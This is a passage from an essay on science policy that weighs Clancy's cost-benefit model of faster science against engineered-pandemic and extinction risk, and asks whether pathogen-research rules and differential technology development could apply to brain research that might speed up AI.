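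Clancy estimates the danger from a forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts debated superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events about a year ahead. From their answers he infers that the time of perils will begin around 2038. After that, an average person's yearly chance of dying from an engineered virus would be higher by 0.0021 percentage points according to the superforecasters and 0.0385 points according to the experts. The experts' figure is roughly equivalent to a pandemic as deadly as covid-19 was in 2021 every three years.

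His simplest calculation imagines a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. If an extra year of danger kills the child, the grandchild will never be born either, so two lives are lost. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the extra year of science. With d as the added yearly risk of death, x as the improvement in a life from higher income and y as the improvement from better health, science is worth having if

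2d < x + y

Clancy puts x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, which makes the total benefit 0.386% of a life. On the experts' forecast, the harm is 2 × 0.0385%, or 0.077%, so the benefit is five times as large. His fuller models give break-even values of d between 0.13% and 0.15%, more than three times the experts' 0.0385%. In the version he prefers, a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

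This result leaves out extinction. To include it, Clancy adds a loss of roughly dₓ · F, where dₓ is the yearly chance that an engineered virus ends civilisation and F is the value of the future people would lose, measured in years of well-being for everyone now alive. The table uses an F of 1,000 years, and its net benefits apart from extinction are calculated backwards from Clancy's results.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
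|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of extinction (dₓ) | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Net benefit of a year of science, apart from extinction | 11 days of well-being | 8 days |
| Expected loss from extinction if F is 1,000 years | 14 hours | About 80 days |
| Value of F at which science breaks even | About 19,000 years | 95 years |

A year of science therefore has expected benefits far greater than its expected harms if the superforecasters are right, but harms about ten times as large as its benefits if the experts are.

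Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Tournament participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risks of extinction. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests that some of them are pessimistic about everything. If the experts are right, he sees an even chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case pausing now is useless. He also sees an even chance that faster science would bring defences sooner and shorten the time of perils. That leaves a probability of ¼ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, that faster science is not worth the added extinction risk.

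He concludes that funders should speed up science and reduce its dangers as two separate goals. He won't multiply the 6% by the value of the future, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. But doing so suggests that faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present well-being, though this leaves out the chance that faster science makes extinction less likely. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for many thousands of years therefore can't dismiss the 6% as small.

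The model also can't settle the case of neuroscience, because Clancy assumes that pausing science wouldn't change when advanced AI arrives, and the dispute is about whether neuroscience affects AI progress. He leaves AI out partly because private companies drive its progress.

One part of the model does apply here. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that AI or something else will change the world so much that past trends stop being useful. At that rate, past trends have only a 22% chance of still being useful after 74 years. If AGI is likely within twenty years, much less of the usual medical benefit of today's brain research will arrive before it, which leaves less benefit to weigh against the danger.

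### Changing the order of discoveries

A pause like Clancy's delays vaccines along with weapons. Differential technology development would delay only the weapons, or speed up the vaccines. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that governments use this approach when they set research budgets and write regulations, and that philanthropists and companies use it too. They treat it as one consideration within wider rules for responsible innovation, and name synthetic biology and AI as promising fields for it. It works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

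In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques were so close together that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs", and that any attempt would break down within a decade. Bird flu research fits his description, since the same result could help a vaccine maker or a terrorist. But Clancy points out that even a few years' separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near. Someone who wants a defence ready before AGI would only need the separation to last until then.

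Sandberg also worked on the proposal, and in a chapter of the same name he cites the Collingridge dilemma: people can influence a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about what it will do. In 1959 nobody could have predicted from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats' brains that computers would recognise faces. By the time this was easy to predict, anyone could build the neural networks that do it.

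The other difficulty is that a funder controls only its own money. If an agency withdraws the 40% of a field's budget that it provides, and others replace half of that money, the budget falls by only 20%. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders kept stem cell research going, and some states paid for it so that scientists wouldn't move abroad.

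In *Differential technology development*, Sandberg finds that no other attempt to stop a technology fully succeeded. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, and when one authority could enforce the rules. They worked badly when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or had a lot to gain from it. Nuclear weapons have been easier to restrict than encryption, which is only mathematics and computer code.

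Sandberg therefore thinks that speeding up protective technologies deserves more attention. A funder can pay for a better vaccine without anyone else's agreement, though other funders may then spend less on vaccines.

### Which tools would work for brain research

The 2026 policy shows that a government can regulate outcomes without a list of germs. This weakens what was, until recently, the obvious objection to copying pathogen policy for brain research, which has no agreed list of dangerous materials.

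Neuroscientists already have to follow parts of that policy. It applies to all federally funded life science, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) points out that institutions must check every such project, including those nobody had thought risky. Some neuroscientists use disabled viruses to trace connections between neurons, so their projects need a real check, though they should normally pass. Projects in countries of concern lose federal funding whatever they study. None of the seven outcomes involves AI.

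Officials could add a neuroscience result to the policy, perhaps "a learning rule that makes AI systems much more capable", but reviewers couldn't recognise it in advance. Virologists can usually say which results would make a virus more dangerous, whereas a neuroscientist who measures how a synapse changes has no comparable way to tell whether an engineer will use the measurement to build a better AI system.

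The probabilities are also very low. For a $2 million grant, the LessWrong memo's more generous estimate scales down to about a one-in-35,000 chance of a discovery that brings AGI forward by years. The pathogen policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, so almost every brain study would pass the same standard. A stricter standard would stop thousands of harmless studies for each dangerous one.

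Another difference is that an escaped virus can start a pandemic without anyone making another decision, while a learning rule becomes dangerous only after an AI developer has tested it, built a system around it and run the system. Regulators therefore have later chances to step in, which is a good reason to concentrate on AI developers. The exception is an algorithm so efficient that a small group could use it unnoticed, which is the case that worries the critic of emulation research.

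Copying the pathogen rules exactly would also miss the most important step, the computational work. The rules allow purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, although a White House group will monitor how biologists use AI, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. This makes some sense in biology, because a virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But an algorithm taken from the cortex can be used as soon as it runs, without a laboratory.

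The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. The White House admits that it needs new laws to stop dangerous pathogen research that receives no federal support. For now, institutions with federal life-science funding must report any such research they do with private money, while the policy only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks. Flourish has private investors, so the threat of losing federal grants would probably not change its plans. If the government stopped funding research on the cortex's algorithm, Flourish would have fewer competitors, and more of the results might end up with one company.

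Review at the funding stage could still help with large programmes. MICrONS was openly meant to improve machine learning, so its funder could easily have asked what would happen if it succeeded. A funder could set up a working group like the Human Brain Project's and have it also consider whether the research might speed up AI. The group would need people who understand AI development, just as the new pathogen body must include experts on security as well as microbiologists.

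Staged release would mean publishing some results immediately and holding others back until someone had considered their effects. The 2026 policy encourages journals to look more closely at papers on potentially dangerous pathogen work, and it lets funders require researchers to warn a journal before submitting one. The bird flu dispute shows that these arrangements must be in place before researchers have results. In brain research, large datasets are easier to control than ideas. Stanford's digital twin team already plans to limit access to some recordings, though its aim is to protect privacy. A connectomics project could publish its map of the hypothalamus first and its map of the cortex later. But a learning rule might fit on one line, like Rosenblatt's, and nobody could withdraw it once a few people had read it. Delays would also slow medical research, and Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively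 favoured open publication for brain emulation.

Funding the safer uses first is the easiest tool to apply to neuroscience, because it doesn't require anyone to stop a private company or predict which study will turn out to be dangerous. Byrnes has in effect proposed this by asking for research on innate drives to come before research on the cortex. Marblestone and Payne's brain maps would carry out part of his plan, although they would include the cortex. A funder worried about advancing AI capabilities could fund the same maps on condition that researchers analyse the hypothalamus and brainstem first.
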